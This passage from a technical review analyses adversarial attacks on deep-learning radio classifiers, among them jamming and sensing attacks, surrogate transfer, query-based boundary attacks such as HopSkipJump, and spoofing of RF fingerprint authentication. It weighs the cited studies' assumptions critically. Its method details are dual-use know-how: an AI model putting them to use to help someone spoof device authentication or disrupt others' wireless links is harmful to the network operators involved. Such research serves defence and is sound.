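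The jammer became less effective as it moved away from either the background source or the receiver. Erpek and colleagues moved it in a circle around the receiver, which increased its distance from the background source from 4.1 to 24.1 units but kept its distance from the receiver the same. The share of packets it missed rose from 1.3% to 21.9%, and throughput rose from 0.038 to 0.182. When they instead moved it away from the receiver by the same amount, it predicted equally well but its signal arrived weaker, and throughput rose from 0.032 to 0.558.

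### Attacking the sensing period

Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019), in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, used the same kind of observation to make the transmitter's classifier err. The adversary again trained on half of 1,000 samples labelled by ACKs. It then transmitted briefly while the transmitter was sensing, rather than jamming the packet, so that an idle channel looked busy. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, the attack changes the classifier's input during operation, not its training data.

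The background source was busier in this simulation, and only 96 of the 500 test slots were idle. Without an attack, the transmitter attempted 98 packets and delivered 95 in the idle slots. Under attack, it attempted four and delivered three, so throughput fell from 98.96% to 3.13% of the possible maximum. The adversary also used much less energy than a jammer would, because the sensing period is much shorter than the packet.

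This attack is closer to a perturbation, but its signal is neither weak nor specially shaped. With the distances and powers that Shi and colleagues give, the signal reaches the transmitter about five times as strong as the noise (a PNR of 7 dB) and half as strong as the real background source. It imitates a busy channel, so the adversary needs no gradient to design it. The surrogate determines when to transmit. Because its input includes the current slot's measurement, the adversary must sense, decide and start transmitting before the transmitter's sensing period ends.

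### Seven positions around an emitter

Making a busy channel look idle is harder, because the adversary has to cancel a signal instead of adding one. Kim and colleagues studied this case. In their setup, a background emitter sends QPSK signals, and a transmitter uses a convolutional network to classify 16 I/Q pairs as "signal" or "noise" and transmits when the result is "noise". The adversary trains a surrogate on the emitter's signals as received at its own location, and labels them by whether the transmitter transmits. It then tries to make the transmitter's network classify "signal" as "noise", so that the transmitter sends while the emitter is active.

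The simulated channel between any two radios a distance $d$ apart is

$$h = d^{-2.7}\, \psi\, h_{\text{ray}},$$

where $\psi$ is a random factor for obstacles (shadowing) and $h_{\text{ray}}$ is another for fading, the fluctuation that arises when reflected copies of a signal add up or cancel. Since $h$ multiplies the samples themselves, the amplitude falls with distance to the power 2.7. Moving from distance $d_1$ to $d_2$ then costs

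$$20 \times 2.7 \times \log_{10}(d_2/d_1) \ \text{dB}.$$

Going from 0.5 to 1.5 weakens the signal by about 26 dB, to roughly 1/380 of its power. Engineers more often apply such an exponent to power than to amplitude. If the simulation applied it to power despite the published formula, the loss would be 13 dB.

The emitter and the transmitter stay one unit apart, and the adversary occupies one of seven positions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the formula and do not account for shadowing or fading.

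| Position | Distance to emitter | Distance to transmitter | Emitter's signal at the adversary, compared with at the transmitter | Perturbation at the transmitter, compared with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +16 dB | 0 dB |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | +16 dB | -16 dB |
| A3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | +16 dB | -19 dB |
| A4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +16 dB | -26 dB |
| A5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| A6 | 1.12 | 0.5 | -3 dB | 0 dB |
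| A7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | -10 dB | 0 dB |

The adversary uses the same surrogate at positions A1 to A4, which differ only in how much of the perturbation reaches the transmitter. From positions A1, A5, A6 and A7, the perturbation has the same average loss on its way to the transmitter, but the adversary trains on signals of different strength. These position labels are unrelated to the attackers A1 to A4 in the protocol tests.

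To compute the perturbation, the adversary takes the gradient of the surrogate's loss for the label "noise" and moves against it:

$$\delta = -\sqrt{P_{\max}}\; \frac{H_{at}^{*}\, \nabla_x L_a}{\|H_{at}^{*}\, \nabla_x L_a\|_2}.$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power budget, $L_a$ is the surrogate's loss and $H_{at}$ is the channel from the adversary to the transmitter. Multiplying by the complex conjugate $H_{at}^{*}$ compensates in advance for the channel's phase rotation and puts more power into samples that the channel passes well. The published formula omits the square root on $P_{\max}$, although the limit applies to the squared length of $\delta$.

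Kim and colleagues plot attack success against PNR. Among A1 to A4, attack success peaked at a higher PNR at greater distances from the transmitter. Kim and colleagues apparently calculate PNR from the transmitted power, since a ratio measured at the receiver would already include the path loss.

Among the other positions, greater distance from the emitter lowered the peak. The surrogate at A1 also did better than the one at A5, even though the A5 surrogate trained on the same distribution of signals as the target. A surrogate therefore doesn't necessarily work best when its data match the target's. According to the formula, the emitter's signal is 16 dB stronger at A1, so cleaner examples may have mattered more than a good match.

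Some of the fall in success between A1 and A7 could come from missed detections rather than from the surrogate's gradient. The adversary attacks only when its own classifier detects the emitter, and a distant adversary has a weaker signal to detect. If it misses a transmission, it sends no perturbation, and the transmitter correctly stays silent. Kim and colleagues do not report how often each surrogate detected the emitter.

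### Why more power can weaken the attack

When the adversary always used its full power, success rose with PNR up to a point and then fell. An idealised cancellation explains this. Let $s$ be the emitter's signal in the window received at the transmitter, and suppose the perturbation arrives exactly aligned as $-as$. The remainder, $(1-a)s$, has $(1-a)^2$ times the original power. At $a = 1$ the signal disappears. At $a = 2$, which takes 6 dB more perturbation power than $a = 1$, the remainder is as strong as the original signal, so the transmitter can again classify the window as "signal".

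An adversary with a copy of the target's classifier could avoid overshooting by searching for the weakest perturbation that changes the label. With this search, its success rose and then levelled off. When Kim and colleagues ran the same search on the surrogate, it did much worse than using full power. As with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, a perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary often fails to cross the target's.

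In these tests the adversary knew the exact window that the transmitter received. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with the adversary's own reception of the same transmission, overall performance fell below that of the other methods and worsened as PNR grew. This is consistent with the cancellation picture. If the adversary's copy arrives with a random phase, the remaining signal has on average $1 + a^2$ times the original power, so extra power only makes the channel look busier. A real detector may respond to more than power, and the copy's phase need not be completely random, but a surrogate alone isn't enough to cancel a signal that the adversary has received through another channel.

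Even this last test made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Kim and colleagues assumed that the adversary's labels always matched the target's decisions, which rules out the ambiguous silences described above. They also assumed that the adversary knew $H_{at}$. An adversary might estimate this channel by listening to the transmitter, because a radio path is normally the same in both directions, but the estimate would soon be outdated if either radio moved. The simulation also left out multipath echoes that spread one symbol into the next and frequency shifts caused by motion. Kim and colleagues expect these effects to widen the gap between surrogate and target.

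### Does the network matter more, or the data?

Kim and colleagues also gave the surrogate more hidden layers than the target, which had a negligible effect on the attack's success. They concluded that the attack transfers between architectures but that differences between channels severely limit it. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler seem to have found the opposite. In their protocol tests, using the wrong type of network weakened the attack considerably, while an attacker who lacked only the training data did fairly well.

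The two studies varied different things:

| | Kim and colleagues | Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | signal or noise | Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G |
| Window | 16 I/Q pairs | 512 I/Q pairs |
| Goal of the attack | "signal" becomes "noise" | any wrong label |
| Largest change to the network | more hidden layers | convolutional instead of recurrent, or the reverse |
| Largest change to the data | emitter's signal between 16 dB stronger and 10 dB weaker than at the target, with fading | a different training set, with added noise but no fading |

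Each study changed one factor a lot and the other only a little, then found that the one it changed more mattered more. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker whose data pass through a different channel, but every channel in their simulation only adds noise, so the surrogate's training signals closely resembled the target's. Kim and colleagues never replaced a convolutional network with a recurrent one.

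Some of the disagreement remains when the changes are similar. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of layers, and this weakened the attack noticeably, especially against the convolutional network. The difference between the tasks is a likely reason. To separate a signal from noise, a network can go a long way by measuring the energy in the window. Suppose its score for "signal" is some increasing function $f$ of the energy $\|x\|_2^2$. The gradient is then

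$$\nabla_x f(\|x\|_2^2) = 2 f'(\|x\|_2^2)\, x,$$

which points along $x$ whatever the function. Two networks with very different layers would still agree perfectly on the direction of the perturbation. No comparably simple rule separates three protocols or 11 modulations, so networks have more freedom to solve those tasks in different ways.

This argument can't fully explain the results for Kim and colleagues' detector. If the surrogates had measured only energy, their training location would have changed the threshold but not the direction of the gradient, and full-power perturbations from A1 and A7 would have been equally effective. Either the networks learned something more than energy, or missed detections account for the difference between A1 and A7.

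The detector's shorter window also limits how much a mismatch between networks can weaken a surrogate's attack. A random direction in 32 dimensions is about 15 dB worse than the ideal one, compared with 30 dB worse in the longer protocol windows.

Neither study settles the question for modulation classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on VT-CNN2, the attacker always had the target's training data. A better test would be to train surrogates of several types on modulated signals received through several fading channels, then attack one target with all of them. Until then, there is no good basis for saying which of the two factors should worry an attacker more.

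### Surrogates trained on recorded signals

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* varied both the network and the data, using real recordings. Its target classifier identifies which of ten LoRa devices, low-power radios for sensors, sent a packet. The paper first considers an attacker who eavesdrops on the victim's devices. It judges this impractical because it would take a huge amount of time and the attacker could not control the intervals between packets or the SNR. The paper's surrogates were trained on 36,000 packets from each device, which a sensor reporting every ten minutes would need 250 days to send.

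The paper's attacker instead builds its own testbed from ten other devices that use the same protocol. This also lets the attacker label the signals, because it knows which device is transmitting. The surrogate and target networks share no classes, since each classifies a different set of ten devices. In non-targeted attacks, universal perturbations computed from the attacker's devices still worked nearly as well as those computed from the victim's.

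The hardest test combined different devices, a different type of network and a perturbation that started only after the attacker had detected the packet. With a recurrent surrogate and a convolutional target at a PSR of -18 dB, the perturbation made the target misidentify 81.7% of packets, while noise of equal power had almost no effect. Perturbations made from signals recorded in August and September worked about as well on signals recorded from the same devices the following December and January.

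The type of network had a less consistent effect than in the protocol tests. One convolutional target misidentified 52.3% of packets when the perturbation came from a convolutional network that differed from it by only two layers, but 86.8% when it came from a recurrent network. The paper doesn't report the PSR for this comparison. If the perturbations differed in strength, the figures are weak evidence of which surrogate was better.

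These results are much more encouraging for an attacker than Kim and colleagues', partly because of how the signals were recorded. The paper describes only one recording setup, with the devices two metres from the receiver and in its line of sight, so the attacker's signals came through practically the same channel as the target's. The classifier also uses a spectrogram, a picture of how a signal's frequencies change over time, processed to remove the effects of the channel. Engineers use this processing to keep a classifier accurate when devices move, but it may also help the attacker by removing much of the difference between what the attacker and the target receive.

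LoRa packets are also unusually easy to learn from. They all begin with the same publicly known preamble, and the classifier uses only that part, so an attacker knows the input in advance except for each device's small distortions. A modulation classifier, by contrast, has to handle data that change from window to window. The experiment also added the perturbation directly to the processed spectrogram, so it tested whether a surrogate's perturbation transfers, but not whether an attacker could transmit a signal that produces that perturbation inside the receiver.

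## Can an attacker learn by probing the receiver?

An attacker who can send signals to the target and observe its responses can search directly for the target's mistakes, which the attacker's own labels cannot reveal. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that attacks using scores are generally stronger than those limited to hard-label feedback, but a radio receiver has little need to transmit its scores.

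### Estimating the gradient from scores

The loss depends only on the scores and the true class, so an attacker who sees the scores can compute it without knowing the weights. Changing one of the window's 256 numbers by a small amount $h$ and querying again gives one entry of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h},$$

where $e_i$ is a vector with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This is a finite difference. The full gradient takes 257 queries, one for the original window and one for each number, and the attacker can then use it in FGSM or PGD.

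Random directions cost less if a rough gradient is enough. The attacker draws $q$ random Gaussian vectors $u_j$ and averages

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + \beta u_j) - L(x)}{\beta}\, u_j,$$

where $\beta$ is a small step. For a window of 256 numbers, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{q/(q+257)}$. Twenty directions give 0.27 and 86 give 0.5, so in the linear picture the attacker needs about 11 dB or 6 dB more power than with the exact gradient.

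These figures are for a window that reaches the classifier unchanged. Over the air, every query arrives with new noise, which also changes the scores. A probe with a tenth of the noise's amplitude changes the loss by only about a tenth as much as the noise does, so the attacker has to use strong probes or average over many queries.

### Following the boundary when only the label returns

With hard-label feedback, a small change to the window almost never changes the label, so the finite difference is nearly always zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) replaces the loss with the distance from the original input to the decision boundary in a given direction, which the attacker can measure from labels alone by binary search. The attacker then uses the random-direction estimator to find directions in which the boundary is closer. The method needs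 no gradient from the target, so it also works on boosted decision trees, for which Cheng and colleagues found small image perturbations within 30,000 queries.

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, developed for images, uses its queries more efficiently. It starts from an input that the target already gets wrong, such as the original plus strong noise, and moves along the boundary towards the original. Write $x^*$ for the original window and $\tilde{x}_t$ for the misclassified version at the start of round $t$. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the target gives $x$ a wrong label and -1 if it gives the right one. A non-targeted round goes as follows:

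1. Find the boundary. Query the midpoint between $\tilde{x}_t$ and $x^*$. If the target gets it wrong, replace the misclassified end with the midpoint, and otherwise replace the correct end. Repeat until the remaining interval is $256^{-3/2}$, or 1/4,096, of its original length, which takes 12 queries. Call the misclassified end $x_t$.
2. Send random probes. Draw $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length one, add a small step $\delta$ along each to $x_t$, and query the results. Directions that lead to wrong labels tend to point across the boundary, so their signed average estimates the gradient's direction:
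$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\big)\, u_b.$$
Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average answer. Subtracting it reduces the error when $x_t$ is not exactly on the boundary and one answer is more common than the other.
3. Take a step. Move from $x_t$ along $\hat{g}$ by $\|x_t - x^*\|_2/\sqrt{t}$, halving the step until the target gives a wrong label. The next round's search then moves back towards the original and usually meets the boundary at a closer point.

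The number of probes grows as $100\sqrt{t}$, because later rounds need a more accurate direction. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived an approximation for that accuracy. With $d$ inputs, $n$ probes around a point on the boundary and a share $\nu$ of answers wrong at random, it gives

$$\cos\varphi \approx \left(1 + \frac{\pi\,(d-1)}{2n\,(1-2\nu)^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

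With labels alone, if every answer is right, 100 probes of a 256-number window give a cosine of 0.45, and 134 give 0.5. Reaching 0.5 takes 86 random directions with scores, so using labels takes only about 50% more probes, plus the search for the boundary.

On small colour images with 3,072 numbers each, Chen and colleagues report a median perturbation length of 0.56 after 1,000 queries to a residual network, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries therefore reduced the perturbation's power by 8.5 dB, and the next 15,000 queries reduced it by about another 4 dB. An older boundary attack, which takes random steps and discards those that fail, still needed a length of 0.27 after 20,000 queries. Forcing one particular wrong label took about 13 dB more power than a non-targeted attack at 1,000 queries, and about 4 dB more at 20,000.

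A small query budget can also produce misleading results. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared HopSkipJump, at about 600 queries per input, with random noise. For 28 of 67 inputs, weak noise changed the label in at least two of three draws, yet for 22 to 27 of those 28, the attack's adversarial point was farther from the original input than the noisy one. This is probably because the line between the original and the misclassified input can cross the decision boundary several times, and the attack's binary search may settle on a distant crossing. The paper recommends restarting the attack several times and always reporting a noise control.

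### A boundary attack on signal detectors

Chinese researchers adapted HopSkipJump to networks that look for several signals in one recording. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks*, in the *Journal of Electronics and Information Technology*, defines success by how many signals disappear. If $C(x)$ is the number of signals the network finds in a recording $x$, the attack succeeds when

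$$C(x') \le \alpha\, C(x).$$

The main experiment required 30% of the detections to disappear, which presumably means $\alpha = 0.7$. The attacker doesn't need scores or weights, but it must learn how many signals the receiver found and be able to submit many altered copies of the same recording. An analyst testing a detector has this access, but a distant jammer would have it only if the receiver revealed its count and the original transmission repeated exactly.

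To save queries, the method probes only the recording's largest components. The researchers chose these because, when they compared the largest 2% of components in a perturbation from the FGM gradient attack with the largest 2% in the signal, 35% of the positions coincided on average, against 2% by chance. If the attacker probes a tenth of the components, the formula for the cosine suggests that about a tenth as many probes give an equally accurate direction within that smaller space, but the perturbation cannot use any part of the gradient outside that space.

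The paper reports mean average precision (mAP), which summarises how well the network finds signals without raising false alarms, and recall, the share of real signals it finds.

| Recordings | mAP | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.872 | 0.813 | – |
| All components perturbed | 0.519 | 0.508 | 48.0% |
| Random noise of the same strength | 0.549 | 0.539 | 40.8% |
| Only large components perturbed | 0.492 | 0.478 | 49.2% |
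| Random noise of the same strength | 0.555 | 0.550 | 36.6% |

Perturbing only large components lowered mAP by a relative 43.6% (38 percentage points) and recall by 41.2% (33.5 points). Noise of the same strength lowered mAP by 36% and recall by 32%, so most of the damage did not depend on the perturbation's shape. Using queries lowered each measure by a further 6 or 7 percentage points and raised the success rate from 36.6% to 49.2%.

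Restricting the probes helped only a little. At the same number of queries, the success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the average perturbation energy fell by 0.15 dB, from 5.18% to 5.00%. If those percentages are relative to the signal's energy, the PSR is about -13 dB, and noise at that level would hardly affect a classifier given one strong signal. A recording with several signals may include weak ones that this noise can mask, which would explain why random noise did so well.

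The number of queries depends on the number of rounds. Attacking one recording for 20 rounds on HopSkipJump's usual schedule would take about 6,200 probes and 240 binary-search queries, plus a few more to choose the step sizes.

### Using the answers to train a surrogate

A boundary attack produces a perturbation for one window, but an attacker who trains a surrogate on the same answers can compute perturbations for any number of windows without further queries, as Lin and colleagues did. *Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* (2022) follows their approach, including the synthetic signals derived from the surrogate's gradients (its Jacobian), and adds a screening step. The attacker generates the initial signals itself and perturbs signals with an ordinary gradient method. It then uses the surrogate to estimate how likely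 each perturbed signal is to cause an error, and sends only the promising ones.

The paper claims a rise of more than 20% in transfer to the target. Screening can raise the transfer rate without improving any of the perturbations. Suppose 40 of 100 perturbed signals would fool the target, and the attacker discards 50, of which five would have worked. The success rate rises from 40% to 70%, but the number of successes falls from 40 to 35. Screening helps an attacker who can choose when to transmit, because it saves power and exposes the attacker less often, but it doesn't help a transmitter that has to disguise every packet.

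An attacker who generates the training signals does not need the target's own data, but must still label each signal with the class the target assigned to it. The target's visible reaction may reveal only whether it assigned one particular class. With only those labels, the attacker can train a surrogate to separate that class from the others, but not to reproduce the target's classification of all 11 modulations.

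### FIRNet and the missing gradient

Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Hacking the Waveform*, trained a network to alter a transmitter's own waveform. FIRNet consists of finite impulse response (FIR) filters, which replace each I/Q sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones:

$$y[n] = \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \phi_i\, x[n-i].$$

Both the samples and the $M$ weights $\phi_i$, called taps, are complex numbers. Training starts with the first tap at one and the others at zero, which leaves the signal unchanged, and then adjusts the taps until the target misidentifies the sender as a chosen device. A radio can easily apply such a filter before transmitting, and the receiver can still decode the attacker's message if the distortion is small enough.

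The target classifier in the radio experiment distinguished five nominally identical transmitters by their hardware flaws with 59% accuracy. An impostor sending unaltered signals passed for its chosen device 20% of the time, as expected by chance. Replaying recordings of the real device raised this to 30%. FIRNet achieved 79% when training could vary each tap component between -1 and 1, and 97% with 20 taps and a range of -10 to 10. With a range of -0.1 to 0.1, the attack failed because the classifier put all the attack's signals in one class. Restuccia and colleagues describe the distortion as minimal because the average taps stayed below one. This is weak evidence, since the unaltered signal corresponds to a single tap of exactly one, and further taps close to that size would be strong echoes.

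The paper describes two different kinds of feedback. Its threat model says the attacker can query the target for a label, or treat acknowledgements and repeat requests as one-bit feedback and count them over a batch of signals. Its training procedure uses more, minimising

$$L(B) = -\sum_{(z,y) \in B} \log O_y(z),$$

where $B$ is a batch of signals and $O_y(z)$ is the target's softmax output, the probability it assigns to the device $y$ that signal $z$ should imitate. As specified, FIRNet therefore needs scores.

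Even scores would not be enough for an attacker to carry out the procedure. Restuccia and colleagues propose to minimise the loss by stochastic gradient descent, which requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the filter's taps. That gradient depends on the channel, the receiver's processing and the target network, none of which the attacker can access. The attacker could estimate it by finite differences, but a filter with 20 complex taps has 40 adjustable numbers, so one update would take 41 batches, or 4,100 transmissions at the experiment's 100 signals per batch. The 97% result shows that a filter can fool the target over a real radio link, but it is not evidence that an attacker could learn the filter from acknowledgements.

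### Learning from accept or reject

In *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack*, Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric (2020) attack a receiver that accepts or rejects transmitters based on their hardware flaws and sends each one its decision. Their attack needs only this one-bit feedback. They point out that nobody had evaluated FIRNet with such limited feedback.

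The attacker's network processes a signal sample by sample and draws a slightly distorted version at random. After the receiver accepts or rejects this version, the attacker adjusts the network's weights to make accepted distortions more likely. This method, called policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning. It differentiates only the probabilities from the attacker's own network, so it doesn't need the missing gradient that FIRNet's training requires.

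In simulation, the receiver at first almost never accepted the attacker's signals at high SNR. With distortion limited to 20% of each I or Q value (a PSR of at most -14 dB), the attacker reached nearly 100% acceptance at an SNR of 20 dB. This took about 100 updates with 256 answers from the receiver each, or 25,600 in total. Karunaratne and colleagues suggest collecting these over 24 hours, one every 3.4 seconds, to arouse less suspicion. Success varied with permitted distortion in a similar way on a testbed of eight software-defined radios (six authorised transmitters, one attacker and one receiver).

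To test whether the attacker had learned to copy a real device, it was trained against one authenticator and its signals were tried on others. A second network of the same design accepted practically all of the signals, and networks with a different output stage accepted between 22% and 89%. A faithful copy of a device's flaws should have worked on all of them, so the attacker had found weaknesses of the particular design. Even the lower rates are far above the starting point, so answers from one receiver can help against another.

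Few real authenticators would keep responding for so long. The receiver rejects nearly every attempt early in the attack, and it could stop answering a transmitter after a few dozen rejections. Karunaratne and colleagues leave for future work the case where the receiver limits its feedback.

### Where could the answers come from?

- Acknowledgements. A receiver that acknowledges a packet has decoded it, but this reveals something about the classifier only if its label affects the outcome. That is true of an authenticator, and of a receiver that chooses its demodulator from the predicted modulation. Many receivers instead learn the modulation from the packet's header, and their acknowledgements would say nothing about a separate classifier.
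- Channel access. A radio that transmits only when its classifier decides "noise" reveals that decision, with the ambiguous silences that also trouble an attacker who merely observes. The attacker can now choose what the radio hears instead of waiting for suitable signals.
- A jammer's reaction. If a jammer attacks only certain modulations, a transmitter can alter its own waveform and see whether the jamming stops. It knows its signal exactly and can repeat it, which suits a boundary method well. The jamming may also stop because the jammer has moved on to someone else.
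- A receiver the attacker owns. An attacker who buys or captures the same model can connect a cable and query it as fast as it runs, without noise and without anyone noticing. If the deployed receiver uses the same weights, a perturbation found this way should work on its classifier, apart from the effects of the radio path. If the owner has since retrained it, the attack depends on transfer again.

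A receiver that only listens offers none of the first three. The boundary method needs only a single yes or no, $\phi$, but the attacker must present nearly the same window thousands of times. A transmitter disguising its own signal can do this, but a jammer trying to disrupt someone else's changing transmission cannot, and would do better to use its queries on a universal perturbation or a surrogate.

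### The cost of 10,000 answers

Ten thousand queries are enough for about 27 rounds of HopSkipJump on a 256-number window. Transmitting them takes almost no time. At a million samples per second, 10,000 windows of 128 samples last

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 128}{1{,}000{,}000} = 1.28 \text{ seconds}.$$

Waiting for the answers takes much longer. At one visible reaction per second, 10,000 answers take 2.8 hours. By comparison, Google's online image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. The next table applies the rate of one answer per second to several attacks. The surrogate in its first row follows Lin and colleagues' method, with an assumed 100 signals at the start.

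| Method | Answers | Time | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate from 100 signals, doubled five times | 3,200 | 53 minutes | a surrogate for any window |
| HopSkipJump, about 27 rounds | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | a perturbation for one window |
| Usama and colleagues' surrogate | 11,000 | 3.1 hours | a surrogate for any window |
| Karunaratne and colleagues' network | 25,600 | 7.1 hours | a way to distort any of its own signals |

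Wrong answers make probing slower. If 30% of reactions mislead the attacker, independently of one another, the attacker must repeat each query 15 times and take the majority answer to be right 95% of the time. Ten thousand queries then require 150,000 reactions, which take about 42 hours.

Even that may not be enough for HopSkipJump. A search for the boundary uses 12 answers in a row, and if each is right 95% of the time, all 12 are right only 54% of the time. One early mistake can leave the search far from the boundary, where the random probes all return the same answer. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on images of handwritten digits with 5% of answers wrong, its median perturbation grew by a factor of about 3.7, which is 11 dB more power. With 10% wrong, the factor was 6.

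Their own version, PopSkipJump, was unaffected at both error rates. Instead of simple halving, it keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary and queries the point whose answer should be most informative. It also avoids voting on the random probes. By the cosine formula, a 30% error rate multiplies the number of probes needed by $1/(1-0.6)^2$, or 6.25, if the attacker sends each probe in a new direction. Voting takes 15 repeats and leaves 5% of the results wrong, so the same accuracy requires about 18.5 times the original number of probes. The 2.8 hours therefore become about 17 hours without voting and more than two days with it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that at high noise levels their attack may need a million queries, which would take over 11 days.

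The probes also have to be strong enough to affect the receiver's answers. HopSkipJump's standard step is 1/256 of the perturbation's length for a window of this size, so the probe is 48 dB below the perturbation. If the perturbation is as strong as the noise, the noise determines nearly every answer. PopSkipJump's step is 16% of the perturbation's length, or 16 dB below it. Larger steps make the answers more reliable but work only if the boundary is fairly straight over the length of the step.

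A symmetric error rate of 30% may be too pessimistic for some kinds of feedback and too optimistic for others. A radio that transmits has almost certainly classified the channel as free ("noise"), so only its silences are ambiguous. If it has data to send half of the time, five independent silences in a row would occur only 3% of the time when the classifier's output was "noise", so five repeats would be as useful as 15 with the symmetric error rate. But the silences may not be independent. A radio with nothing to send for the next minute stays silent for all 60 queries in that minute, and voting among them can't correct the error. The attacker would have to spread the repeats over a longer period, which gives the channel and the receiver's software more time to change.

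The receiver's owner can also watch for the probing. Boundary attacks send long series of nearly identical inputs, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a defence that compares each query to an image classifier with earlier ones. It detected attack sequences, including HopSkipJump's, within an average of 20 queries for small images and 45 for large ones. Twenty queries would be enough for one boundary search and eight probes. This defence is harder to apply to radio because legitimate transmitters also send repetitive signals. Every packet of a given protocol may begin with the same preamble, and a sensor may send the same reading all day.

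## What survives the channel, timing errors and filtering?

In most transfer and query experiments, the classifier receives the perturbation exactly as the attacker computed it. In a real radio attack, the perturbation crosses a channel, may arrive at the wrong time, and passes through the receiver's processing. Any of these can weaken it, even when the attacker knows the model.

### Three places to launch an attack

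Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, sort attacks by where the perturbation enters.

- Direct access. The attacker adds the perturbation at the classifier's input, inside the receiver. Nothing changes it on the way, so an unknown model is the only obstacle. The transfer tests between architectures all worked like this. It is an odd position for a real attacker, who would have to break into the receiver's processing chain and still not have the model.
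- Self-protect. A transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. The two stay aligned with each other, but noise and frequency errors alter both, and the transmitter doesn't know where the eavesdropper's windows begin. If the model is also unknown, the transmitter needs extra perturbation power to make up for a poor surrogate, and this power also reaches the intended receiver.
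- Cover. A separate device sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the eavesdropper. The signal and the perturbation pass through different channels and have no common timing. A hostile jammer faces the same difficulties. Flowers and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Flowers and colleagues measure the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly, because hiding a transmission is of little use if the receiver can't decode it. Researchers working with photographs instead ask whether a person would notice the change.

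### What hiding a signal costs

Flowers and colleagues simulated white-box FGSM attacks on a network similar to VT-CNN2 and trained on RML2016.10a. With direct access, a PSR of -10 dB pushed accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to reduce accuracy as much, so FGSM's measured advantage was much smaller than the 24 dB expected in the ideal linear case.

They then sent the perturbed signals through simulated noise. At a PSR of -8 dB, a BPSK transmission fooled the eavesdropper nearly every time when the eavesdropper received a strong signal, and about 80% of the time when its SNR was 10 dB. To keep its original bit error rate, the transmitter had to raise its power by about 2 dB. At a PSR of -4 dB, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to roughly zero, and the required power increase rose to about 4 dB.

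When a modulation's symbols are more closely spaced, smaller perturbations cause bit errors. Even without noise, 8PSK had bit errors at PSRs of -8 dB and above, and the receiver decoded about 16% of 16QAM bits wrongly at -4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. This is a problem for attacks on an unknown model, because they need stronger perturbations. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target's, the attack needs 6 dB more perturbation power. An attack that would need a PSR of -14 dB with full knowledge of the model then needs -8 dB, the level at which an 8PSK transmitter starts to corrupt its own message.

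Noise can also protect the eavesdropper. In one BPSK example with a PSR of -10 dB, the network on average recovered the right label once the noise had about half the power of the perturbation. Single examples of 8PSK and 16QAM did not show this effect. An attacker with direct access avoids the problem because the window already contains its noise when the attacker computes the gradient, whereas over the air the noise is added afterwards.

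Small frequency errors also weakened the attack. When the eavesdropper misjudged the carrier frequency by 0.1% of the sample rate, its accuracy under attack was about 10% higher. At a million samples per second, this error is 1 kHz, or one part per million of a 1 GHz carrier. It rotates the phase by 46 degrees over a 128-sample window. The signal and perturbation rotate together, but the perturbation no longer matches the network's gradient for the rotated signal.

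### A universal perturbation through a fading channel

The team that moved an adversary among seven positions around an emitter also attacked modulation classifiers through a fading channel. They describe the attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* and extend it in a journal paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*. The attacker knows the distribution of its channel to the receiver but not the channel's current state, and proceeds as follows:

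1. Train a surrogate of the target, which is VT-CNN2 trained on half of RML2016.10a.
2. Collect $N$ labelled windows $x^{(n)}$ and draw $N$ random channels $H^{(n)}$ from the known distribution.
3. For each pair, compute a perturbation on the surrogate with an attack that allows for the channel, such as
$$\delta^{(n)} \propto H^{(n)*}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(n)}, y^{(n)}).$$
4. Stack the $\delta^{(n)}$, find their first principal direction $v_1$ as Sadeghi and Larsson did, and transmit $\sqrt{P_{\max}}\, v_1$.

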